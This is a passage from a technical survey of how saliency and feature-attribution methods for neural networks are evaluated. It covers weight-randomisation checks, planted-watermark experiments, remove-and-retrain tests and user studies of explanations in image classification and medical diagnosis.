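
These were comparisons of example maps by eye, but they are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They don't show that the method is reliable on ordinary images. The plain gradient did change on Adebayo and colleagues' images, which suggests that the trained and random networks were sensitive to different pixels there and that guided backpropagation didn't show the difference. But the gradient may have changed only because it is noisy.

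### Why noisy maps do well

Binder and colleagues considered that alternative after finding that two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods in tests that randomized the weights. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of the image and measured how far the predicted probability fell, the same methods did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

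Part of the explanation lies in the formula for SSIM. For one patch of two maps A and B, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a map's average score in the patch, σ² is the variance of its scores, σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the averages are equal, both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If the covariance is 0.5, the SSIM is about 0.5. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the SSIM is 0.005.

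Low similarity counts as success in this test, so a method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would get a near-perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so rapidly that they resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage over smoother ones. SSIM can't distinguish this noise-like variation from real dependence on the weights.

The other part of the explanation is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with new random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger. A theorem by Binder and colleagues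 implies that the weak ones will outweigh a positive contribution from the strong ones at most about 3% of the time.

Skip connections preserve even more of the original activations because they carry them past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had barely changed.

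This is a good defence of methods that change slowly in the early steps of the cascade, but it doesn't explain the bone X-rays, where every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should affect the explanation. They advise using the test only to establish whether the weights have any effect on the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts to repair the test

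*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the advantage of noisy maps by averaging the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also starts randomising at the bottom layer, so that trained early layers can't keep feeding the same information upwards.

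With this version, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation hardly changed, as expected if Binder and colleagues are right. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the image classifier VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either averaging 50 maps leaves a lot of noise, or most of the gap has another cause.

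Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels whose scores fall in bin i. A map with its pixels split evenly between two bins has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If randomising the network spreads the scores evenly over four bins, the entropy doubles to 1.39 and the result is 1. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should have higher entropy.

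This avoids SSIM's problem with noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If the highlights moved from the dog to the sky and the scores kept the same values, the result would be 0, as it would for an unchanged map.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) evaluates attribution for classifiers of aerial and satellite images. It uses Efficient MPRT and a second test, which keeps the weights fixed and compares the map for the target class with the map for another class. The second test can detect methods that depend on the weights but produce nearly the same map for every class.

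### Text, object detectors and transformers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascading test on BERT, which they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The scores from integrated gradients became unrelated to the original ones, with a median cosine similarity near zero, whether or not the method multiplied by the input. The researchers suggest this happened because the numbers in a word's embedding have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and because a word's score is a sum over all these numbers, in which positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

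They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But some of that difference comes from their using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The signed rank correlation for the image maps had also dropped to about zero once the last layer was random.

For object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, the outcome depended more on the network than on the attribution method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) scored how much the maps changed on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed or the map looked like an edge detector's output. A higher score means more sensitivity to the weights.

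| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues take this as a sign that newer detectors such as EfficientDet-D0 are easier to explain. They also give a simpler reason for the guided backpropagation result. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so its maps for that detector were in effect plain gradient maps. On Faster R-CNN, both the trained and the random network produced a checkerboard pattern, which kept the SSIM high. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 images.

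They also trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. Every method's maps for this detector differed from its maps for a properly trained one, though for some objects only the texture and strength of the scores changed.

The randomisation test has become a routine check for new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and reports that the structure in its maps disappears as soon as the first layer is random. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) apply the cascading test to a vision transformer they designed so that each image patch contributes separately to the output. The correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 when the classification layer was randomised, then levelled off. They conclude that the highlighted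 regions are what the model sees, but the result supports only the weaker claim that the map depends on the weights. A plateau above zero could come from structure that the image or the architecture puts into every map.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass that produces a map as a collection of routes from the output through the hidden units to the input, each with a probability. It measures how much two networks' routes differ on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no shared routes. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after all the weights were randomized. But the routes differed from the original ones about as much as routes differ between two random networks.

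On this account, the backward pass did depend on the weights, but much of that dependence was lost when the routes were summed into one score per pixel. However, the distance treats every hidden unit as distinct, so renumbering the units in a layer would increase it even though the network would still compute the same function. Users also see only the map, not the routes, so the map's failure still matters.

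### What a failure or a pass justifies

Suppose an engineer retrains an X-ray classifier to stop it relying on a hospital's mark. If a method produces the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one, the engineer can't use that map to check whether the retraining worked. Clearly failing this test therefore rules a method out for debugging, at least for similar images with the scores displayed the same way. A failure should count as clear only if the map stays the same when all the layers are random, since a faithful map may change little when only some of them are.

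A pass shows only that the weights have some effect on the map. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator, and coloured the pixels with its output, would pass without explaining anything. A pass also doesn't mean that a method reveals the network's internal steps. The plain gradient passes, but it can't distinguish networks A and B, which compute min(x1, x2) in different ways.

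Replacing every weight also changes a network far more than the faults engineers usually look for. An attribution map may change completely when all the weights are replaced, yet look the same whether or not the network relies on a hospital's mark. Testing whether the map reveals this reliance requires a network whose reliance on the mark is already known.

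## Experiments with a known answer and tests that remove features

Nobody can look up which pixels an ordinary classifier relies on, so researchers test attribution methods in two other ways. Some plant a feature in the training data, so that they know what the network has learned to use, and check whether the methods assign that feature a high score. Others remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls.

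### A watermark in three roles

Clark and colleagues put a translucent watermark on photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. They made three datasets:

- *Confounded*: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark, which makes it a spurious feature.
- *Balanced*: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it, so it carries no information about the label.
- *No watermark*: none of the photographs has it.

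They trained small convolutional networks on each dataset and tested every network on all three datasets. The table gives the AUROC (also called the AUC) in percent, so 50 is chance level.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

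The networks in the first row learned the shortcut. They scored higher than any others while the watermark was still correlated with dogs, and their scores fell 13 points when it no longer was.

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to a copy of every test photograph and computed attribution maps for both versions. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a randomised variant of integrated gradients), deconvolution (a close relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of LRP: the epsilon rule and the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For each map they computed

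(average |score| of the watermark's pixels) / (average |score| of all pixels)

The ratio was about 1 for photographs without the watermark and about 2 for photographs with it, whichever dataset the network was trained on. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains (R²).

| Method | Watermark in the test image | Training data, all three kinds | Training data, confounded against balanced |
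|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |

The last column matters most for debugging. The maps look almost the same whether the network uses the watermark as a shortcut or the watermark has nothing to do with the label. Over all the test images, the confounded networks did give the watermark slightly more credit. The difference was statistically clear but too small to see in a single map. The middle column is higher because the watermark got its largest share of credit from networks trained without watermarks, so the higher score doesn't help an engineer find shortcuts.

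An edge detector that uses no network behaved much the same way, and the presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in its ratio. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly highlight what stands out in the test image.

They also repeated the experiment with the colour coding inverted, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The networks classified about as well as before, but adding the watermark now lowered its area's share for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, and for integrated gradients in two of the three training conditions. The share still rose for deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule. The choice of baseline partly explains the reversal, at least for Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients, which use an explicit baseline. A baseline of zero means black under the first coding and white under the second, and a pale watermark is far from black and close to white.

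A second study changed the lightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were brighter. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on lightness. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more credit in bright images and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Only deconvolution behaved as a user would want, giving lightness extra credit in both dark and bright images, and only for the confounded networks.

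### How far the watermark result reaches

The ratio uses absolute values, so it ignores the sign of each score. Suppose the watermark has four pixels. In a confounded network, their scores might be (1, 1, 1, 1), because they all count towards "dog". In a balanced network, they might be (1, −1, 1, −1), because the network uses the pixels only to correct for the watermark's effect on the picture underneath. The average absolute score is 1 in both cases, but the sums are 4 and 0. Integrated gradients also looked much better in the weight-randomisation experiments when researchers compared signed scores. Some methods might therefore do better on a signed version of the watermark test, although many users see only absolute values.

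The watermark also overlaps real content in the upper part of the photograph, so a network trained on balanced data has to classify the image despite it. Such a network may use the watermark as a suppressor, in which case a map that attributes importance to it correctly describes the model. Even the networks trained without watermarks responded to them, since their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced data and 84.7 on confounded data. The experiment varied whether the watermark was informative about the label, not simply whether the network's output depended on it. The results are good evidence that these maps can't distinguish a shortcut from a nuisance, but weaker evidence that the maps don't depend on the network.

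The empty area where the watermark would be should also have received extra credit, because for a confounded network a missing watermark is evidence for "cat". It didn't, which is harder to excuse than the rest of the result. Scores measured from a black baseline aren't suited to showing the effect of a missing watermark. Using a watermarked copy of the photograph as the baseline could show it, but the engineer would already need to suspect the watermark.

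Clark and colleagues tested each method with its default settings on one small architecture. They left out the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, whose maps had changed when other researchers randomised a network's weights. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet.

### Forcing a network to use the planted feature

The networks in the watermark study could still use the animals to classify the images. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) prevented this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They collected photographs of eight bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class, and trained networks to separate two species at a time. Apart from luck, a network that ignores the alteration can reach an accuracy of at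 most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the species doesn't help predict the label, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

Earlier benchmarks lacked this guarantee. One gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also get high accuracy from the animals alone.

They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, using watermarks, blurring, pixel noise and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 passed 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the total absolute score should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the score in regions that covered 40% of the image.

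This is a strict standard. If a watermark covers 10% of an image and each of its pixels scores five times as much as a pixel elsewhere, the watermark stands out clearly on the map but gets only 36% of the total score. A low share can result from small scores spread over the rest of the image, which a user would ignore.

Changes in the share are more informative than its level. For watermarks, SHAP's share rose steadily as a network's accuracy improved during training, and it fell as r increased and the bird became more useful. SHAP therefore tracked reliance on the watermark, whereas Gradient SHAP barely did in Clark and colleagues' study. The two studies used different methods, but they also compared different degrees of reliance, and Zhou and colleagues' networks ranged from depending entirely on the watermark to having little need of it. SHAP's share showed no such pattern for blurring,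 noise or the colour changes.

Two other findings suggest that attribution is of limited help in finding unknown faults, because it worked best on faults that a person might have spotted anyway. SHAP assigned more importance to a watermark when its lettering was larger, although the network relied on small lettering just as much. The maps were also often better for detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence.

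Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the networks could only reach their accuracy of over 97% by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received just 8.6% of the attention weight in one of the networks, hardly more than if the weight had been spread evenly over all words. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone did much better. But when a review also contained articles unrelated to its label, these models selected some of those too.

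They advise developers to test the planned method before using it to explain the real network, by training another network that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it.

### Evidence that moves around

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the plain gradient on images made of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed square pattern. Networks trained on this dataset, BlockMNIST, were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient highlighted the pattern's block as well as the digit's.

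When the digit was always at the top, the gradient of a standard network highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues therefore suspect *feature leakage*, in which the map for one image marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

A simplified version of their data shows how this can happen. An input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which is the label, and all the others are 0. The function

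f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every input correctly. If x3 is 1, the gradient is still 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five. That is a correct description of the function, since raising any of the five would raise the output. It just doesn't show where the evidence is in this input. Gradient times input does, because it gives x3 a score of 1 and everything else 0. Multiplying by the input works well here because 0 really does mean that nothing is there.

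A linear function cannot avoid this leakage, because its gradient is the same for every input. A network with a hidden layer could in principle respond only to the number that matters. But Shah and colleagues prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, at least one of the solutions that training can approach has the same leakage, with equal gradients in every place where evidence can occur. Adversarially trained networks largely avoided the leakage, and their gradients highlighted only the digit.

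On BlockMNIST, the gradient reflects what the network learned from the whole dataset and too little of the image being explained. This is almost the opposite of the fault seen in the watermark study.

### When attributions find the planted feature

Some recent experiments had better results. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) scores the pixels of training images for their influence on a test prediction. Its test added a patch to a growing share of the dog images in CIFAR-10. As the share grew, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, so the networks were learning to use the patch as a shortcut. The fraction of top-scoring pixels inside the patch rose as the share grew. Part of that rise may be automatic, because when more training images have the patch, more of the selected images have one to highlight.

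*Hide and Seek* (2026) scores human-readable concepts instead of pixels. It varied the share of the data in which a shortcut was available, then compared the credit its method gave to real concepts with the classifier's accuracy when the shortcut didn't help. The two fell together, with correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three variants of a competing method tracked what the classifier relied on in both datasets.

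In these successes, as in SHAP's success on watermarks, the experimenters looked for a trend across a series of networks that differed in how much they relied on the planted feature. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) turns this into a method. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. An engineer with a suspect network can make a similar comparison if they can train other networks. Clark and colleagues' results suggest that a bright watermark on a single map from one network means little.

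How well attribution methods work also depends on the kind of feature. The clearest successes involved something visible and confined to a small area, and the gradient did well on BlockMNIST once the digit stayed in one place. Results were much worse for diffuse changes, such as blurring or a shift in hue, and for the absence of a feature.

### Removing the features with the highest scores

Planted features only test networks that someone trained for the purpose. Removal tests can be run on any network. For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models. Let R be the highest-scoring words and p the probability of the predicted class. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes them, the two measures compare the full text with the text after a cut:

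- comprehensiveness = p(all words) − p(all words except R)
- sufficiency = p(all words) − p(only R)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a review being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 when the word "superb" is removed, and to 0.85 when only "superb" is kept. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.50, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful choice of words should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

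Zhou and colleagues point out that removal tests, like occlusion, can miss features that substitute for each other. Clark and colleagues object that methods score better on these tests when they attribute importance to suppressors, though removing a suppressor does make the model worse.

A more basic problem is that a review with words removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model can detect whether a text is intact or cut and change its output only for cut texts. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.16 to 0.66, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on intact texts, stayed at 58.2. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The measure therefore depends heavily on how a model behaves on texts it would never be given in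 use.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

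Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a given percentage of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages. The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method.

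In a small artificial example, Hooker and colleagues ranked 12 useless features above the 4 informative ones. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

On three large image collections, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

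The treatment of signs partly explains the poor results. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods made them perform slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't change the order of the absolute values, so the gain presumably comes from moving pixels with large negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A user who looks at absolute values already has the better ranking.

Shah and colleagues retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy when the researchers kept less than 40% of each image. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients gave higher accuracy.

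ROAR trains a new network on the altered inputs so that they are familiar to it, but this means it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, carry the same information and the original network uses only x1. An attribution that gives x1 all the credit is right, but when x1 is removed, the new network can learn to use x2 and lose no accuracy. Zhou and colleagues object to ROAR for this reason. *GANMEX* (2020) accepts that the test mostly indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. A good ROAR score is therefore mainly evidence about the data and only indirect evidence about the model.

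### Holes that give away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR. For example, if the label is whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR removes it. But the retrained network can infer the label from the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR gives the method a low score.

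They make this precise with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the hole. If the hole is plainly visible in the altered image, the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

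The proposed remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In experiments, this made the ranking of methods depend less on whether the pixels with the highest or the lowest scores were removed first. With this filling, skipping the retraining changed the results little. That cut computation by up to 99% and meant the test used the original network again.

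Even so, both tests favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels without using information about any network. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random positions, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Scattered holes are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than large ones. This may help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods seemed to remove whole objects.

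Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps, or replaced each score with the highest score nearby. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 combinations of dataset, map and percentage removed, and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that a method matched Grad-CAM on ROAR after smoothing.

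A two-pixel example shows how maps can lose all their information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Some maps rank the first pixel higher and some the second, depending on the model, so removing the top-ranked pixel destroys the information about the label in only some cases. If the maps instead always rank the first pixel higher, regardless of the model, removal destroys that information every time and the ROAR score improves.

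Some of the gains from blurring may be real. A blurred map contains no new information, but averaging can cancel noise in the scores and bring the ranking closer to the regions the network uses. The two tests can't separate this benefit from their bias toward large holes. The same problem complicates the comparison by Bhusal and colleagues, who used ROAD to judge the faithfulness of maps from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, because the maps may differ in shape as well as accuracy.

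### Interventions that the model was trained to handle

Retraining makes altered inputs familiar but changes the network. Another option is to train the original network on altered inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds this into a definition of faithfulness with two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the scores predict how the output will change under a given set of interventions, to within a tolerance ξ.
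- *Validity*: the model's training included the kind of altered input that those interventions produce.

Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict. A gradient may fail on agreement because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while a user usually wants to know the effect of removing a word. Occlusion with an unfamiliar baseline fails on validity.

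The paper's model, Steerling-8B, learned from partly masked text, so occlusion with the mask token as the baseline satisfies validity. Agreement is automatic when one token is masked, because the score is the measured effect, so it is a real test only when several tokens are masked together. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), the occlusion scores are (1, 1), which gives a predicted drop of 2 when both features are masked, but the output falls by only 1. The smallest possible ξ therefore depends on how strongly the tokens interact and on which combinations a user wants to ask about.

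These conditions clearly improve on measuring a drop without asking why it happened. They are hard to meet because a developer has to satisfy the second one during training or fine-tuning. Someone who receives an ordinary finished model can check agreement, but choosing a better attribution method won't make the model's response to missing words meaningful.

Training on masked text removes the doubt about unfamiliar inputs, but it also makes the scores of a very accurate model mostly describe the data, as with conditional Shapley values. If one of two redundant words is masked, a well-trained model can infer it from the other, so the masked word's score will be close to zero. Two accurate models that use redundant words differently may therefore get nearly the same scores.

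## Studies of users and of attribution in practice

Tests that remove features or plant watermarks compare an attribution map with the network without anyone having to read the map. A user study gives attributions to people and measures whether they do a task better. It can show that maps are useful for that task, but on its own it can't show whether they describe the model accurately, because an inaccurate map may still draw attention to something helpful and an accurate one may be unreadable.

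### Checking an AI's answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs, and the rest judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

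Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. One group saw nothing else. Each of the others also saw one of these aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score
- a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a photograph and takes no account of the classifier
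- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

| Aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, no map made much difference. On dogs, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with confidence alone.

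The maps appear more useful if one leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest to match the usual mix of easy and hard ImageNet photographs. A simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people with maps reached up to 88.8%. But the salient-object detector's map also helped, even though it contains no information about the classifier, so some of the benefit must have another source. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people with this map rejected labels more often, which helps whenever the label is wrong.

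Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 76.7% of the time. Both groups were tiny, but expertise didn't make Grad-CAM reliable.

Later experiments had similar results on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who got an AI's predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who got no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations added about one percentage point.

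Even this small effect may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significantly different from zero in those with a low risk. The average includes explanations that use similar examples or counterfactuals (changes to the input that would alter the output) as well as attributions, though the type of explanation made no significant difference.

Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is nearly zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments and finds that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. It argues that an explanation can improve a decision only if it adds information about the right answer that the person doesn't already have. Most readers can tell that a film review is positive, so highlighting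 "superb" adds nothing, but they are presumably less sure how to recognize a fake one.

### Why a plausible map can make a wrong answer convincing

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a prediction and its Grad-CAM map, and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

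Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, they had no group without maps, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps caused the misplaced trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the fine-grained ratings used in HIVE are unreliable, although its criticism is mainly about a different type of explanation. Nguyen and colleagues, who did have a comparison group, found that people tended to accept labels more often when they saw an explanation, except with the salient-object detector.

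In another HIVE experiment, participants chose between four candidate classes. They saw one Grad-CAM map per class, without the class names. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which class did the classifier predict? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the classifier was wrong, people could still often tell from the maps which class it had predicted, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct one. The maps therefore carried information about the classifier but didn't help people notice its mistakes.

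A classifier can rely on the right region of an image and still misclassify it. People may assume that mistakes come from relying on the wrong region, and so take a map that highlights the right one as confirmation of the label. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird. The map would probably have highlighted the bird for the correct label too.

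An attribution map is evidence for a label only to the extent that it would look different if the label were wrong. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, and the map highlights the bird for 90% of correct labels and 85% of wrong ones. A map that highlights the bird should then raise a user's confidence in the label from 80% to about 81%. Users whose confidence rises much further will accept too many wrong labels, even if every map describes the network perfectly.

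Similar training images can reveal a classifier's mistake because they show what the label means. For example, lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack, and someone who knows neither bird can see the difference. Training images helped less with adversarial images of dogs, where they often showed a nearly identical breed and people tended to accept the classifier's label.

### Doctors and patients

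Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), the lay people judged whether photographs of moles showed cancer, and the doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The AI gave its prediction with only its confidence, or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model.

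Every type of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The doctors were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Both groups' results cast some doubt on the idea that explanations let people check an AI. A person who always agrees with an AI that is right 85% of the time will also be right 85% of the time, whatever the explanation shows.

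People relied on the AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, so the researchers suggest that users commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's output.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about 25% less time. But they were reading the same images a second time, which could explain some of the gain in speed and accuracy. A map also shows where the AI predicts a tumour. The study had no group that received only the AI's prediction, so it cannot show how much the explanation added.

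Studies of what doctors think of explanations are even harder to interpret. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations. Those explanations combined text with marked regions, so the results can't be attributed to the marked regions alone, and more trust is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports better diagnoses.

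In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of all the techniques. One surgeon objected that a map shows where the AI is looking but not whether it is confident. Another wrote that the maps emphasised the most obvious boundaries and neglected the neighbouring areas, which are the most dangerous in an operation. If the model did rely on the obvious boundaries, the second complaint may be about the model rather than the maps.

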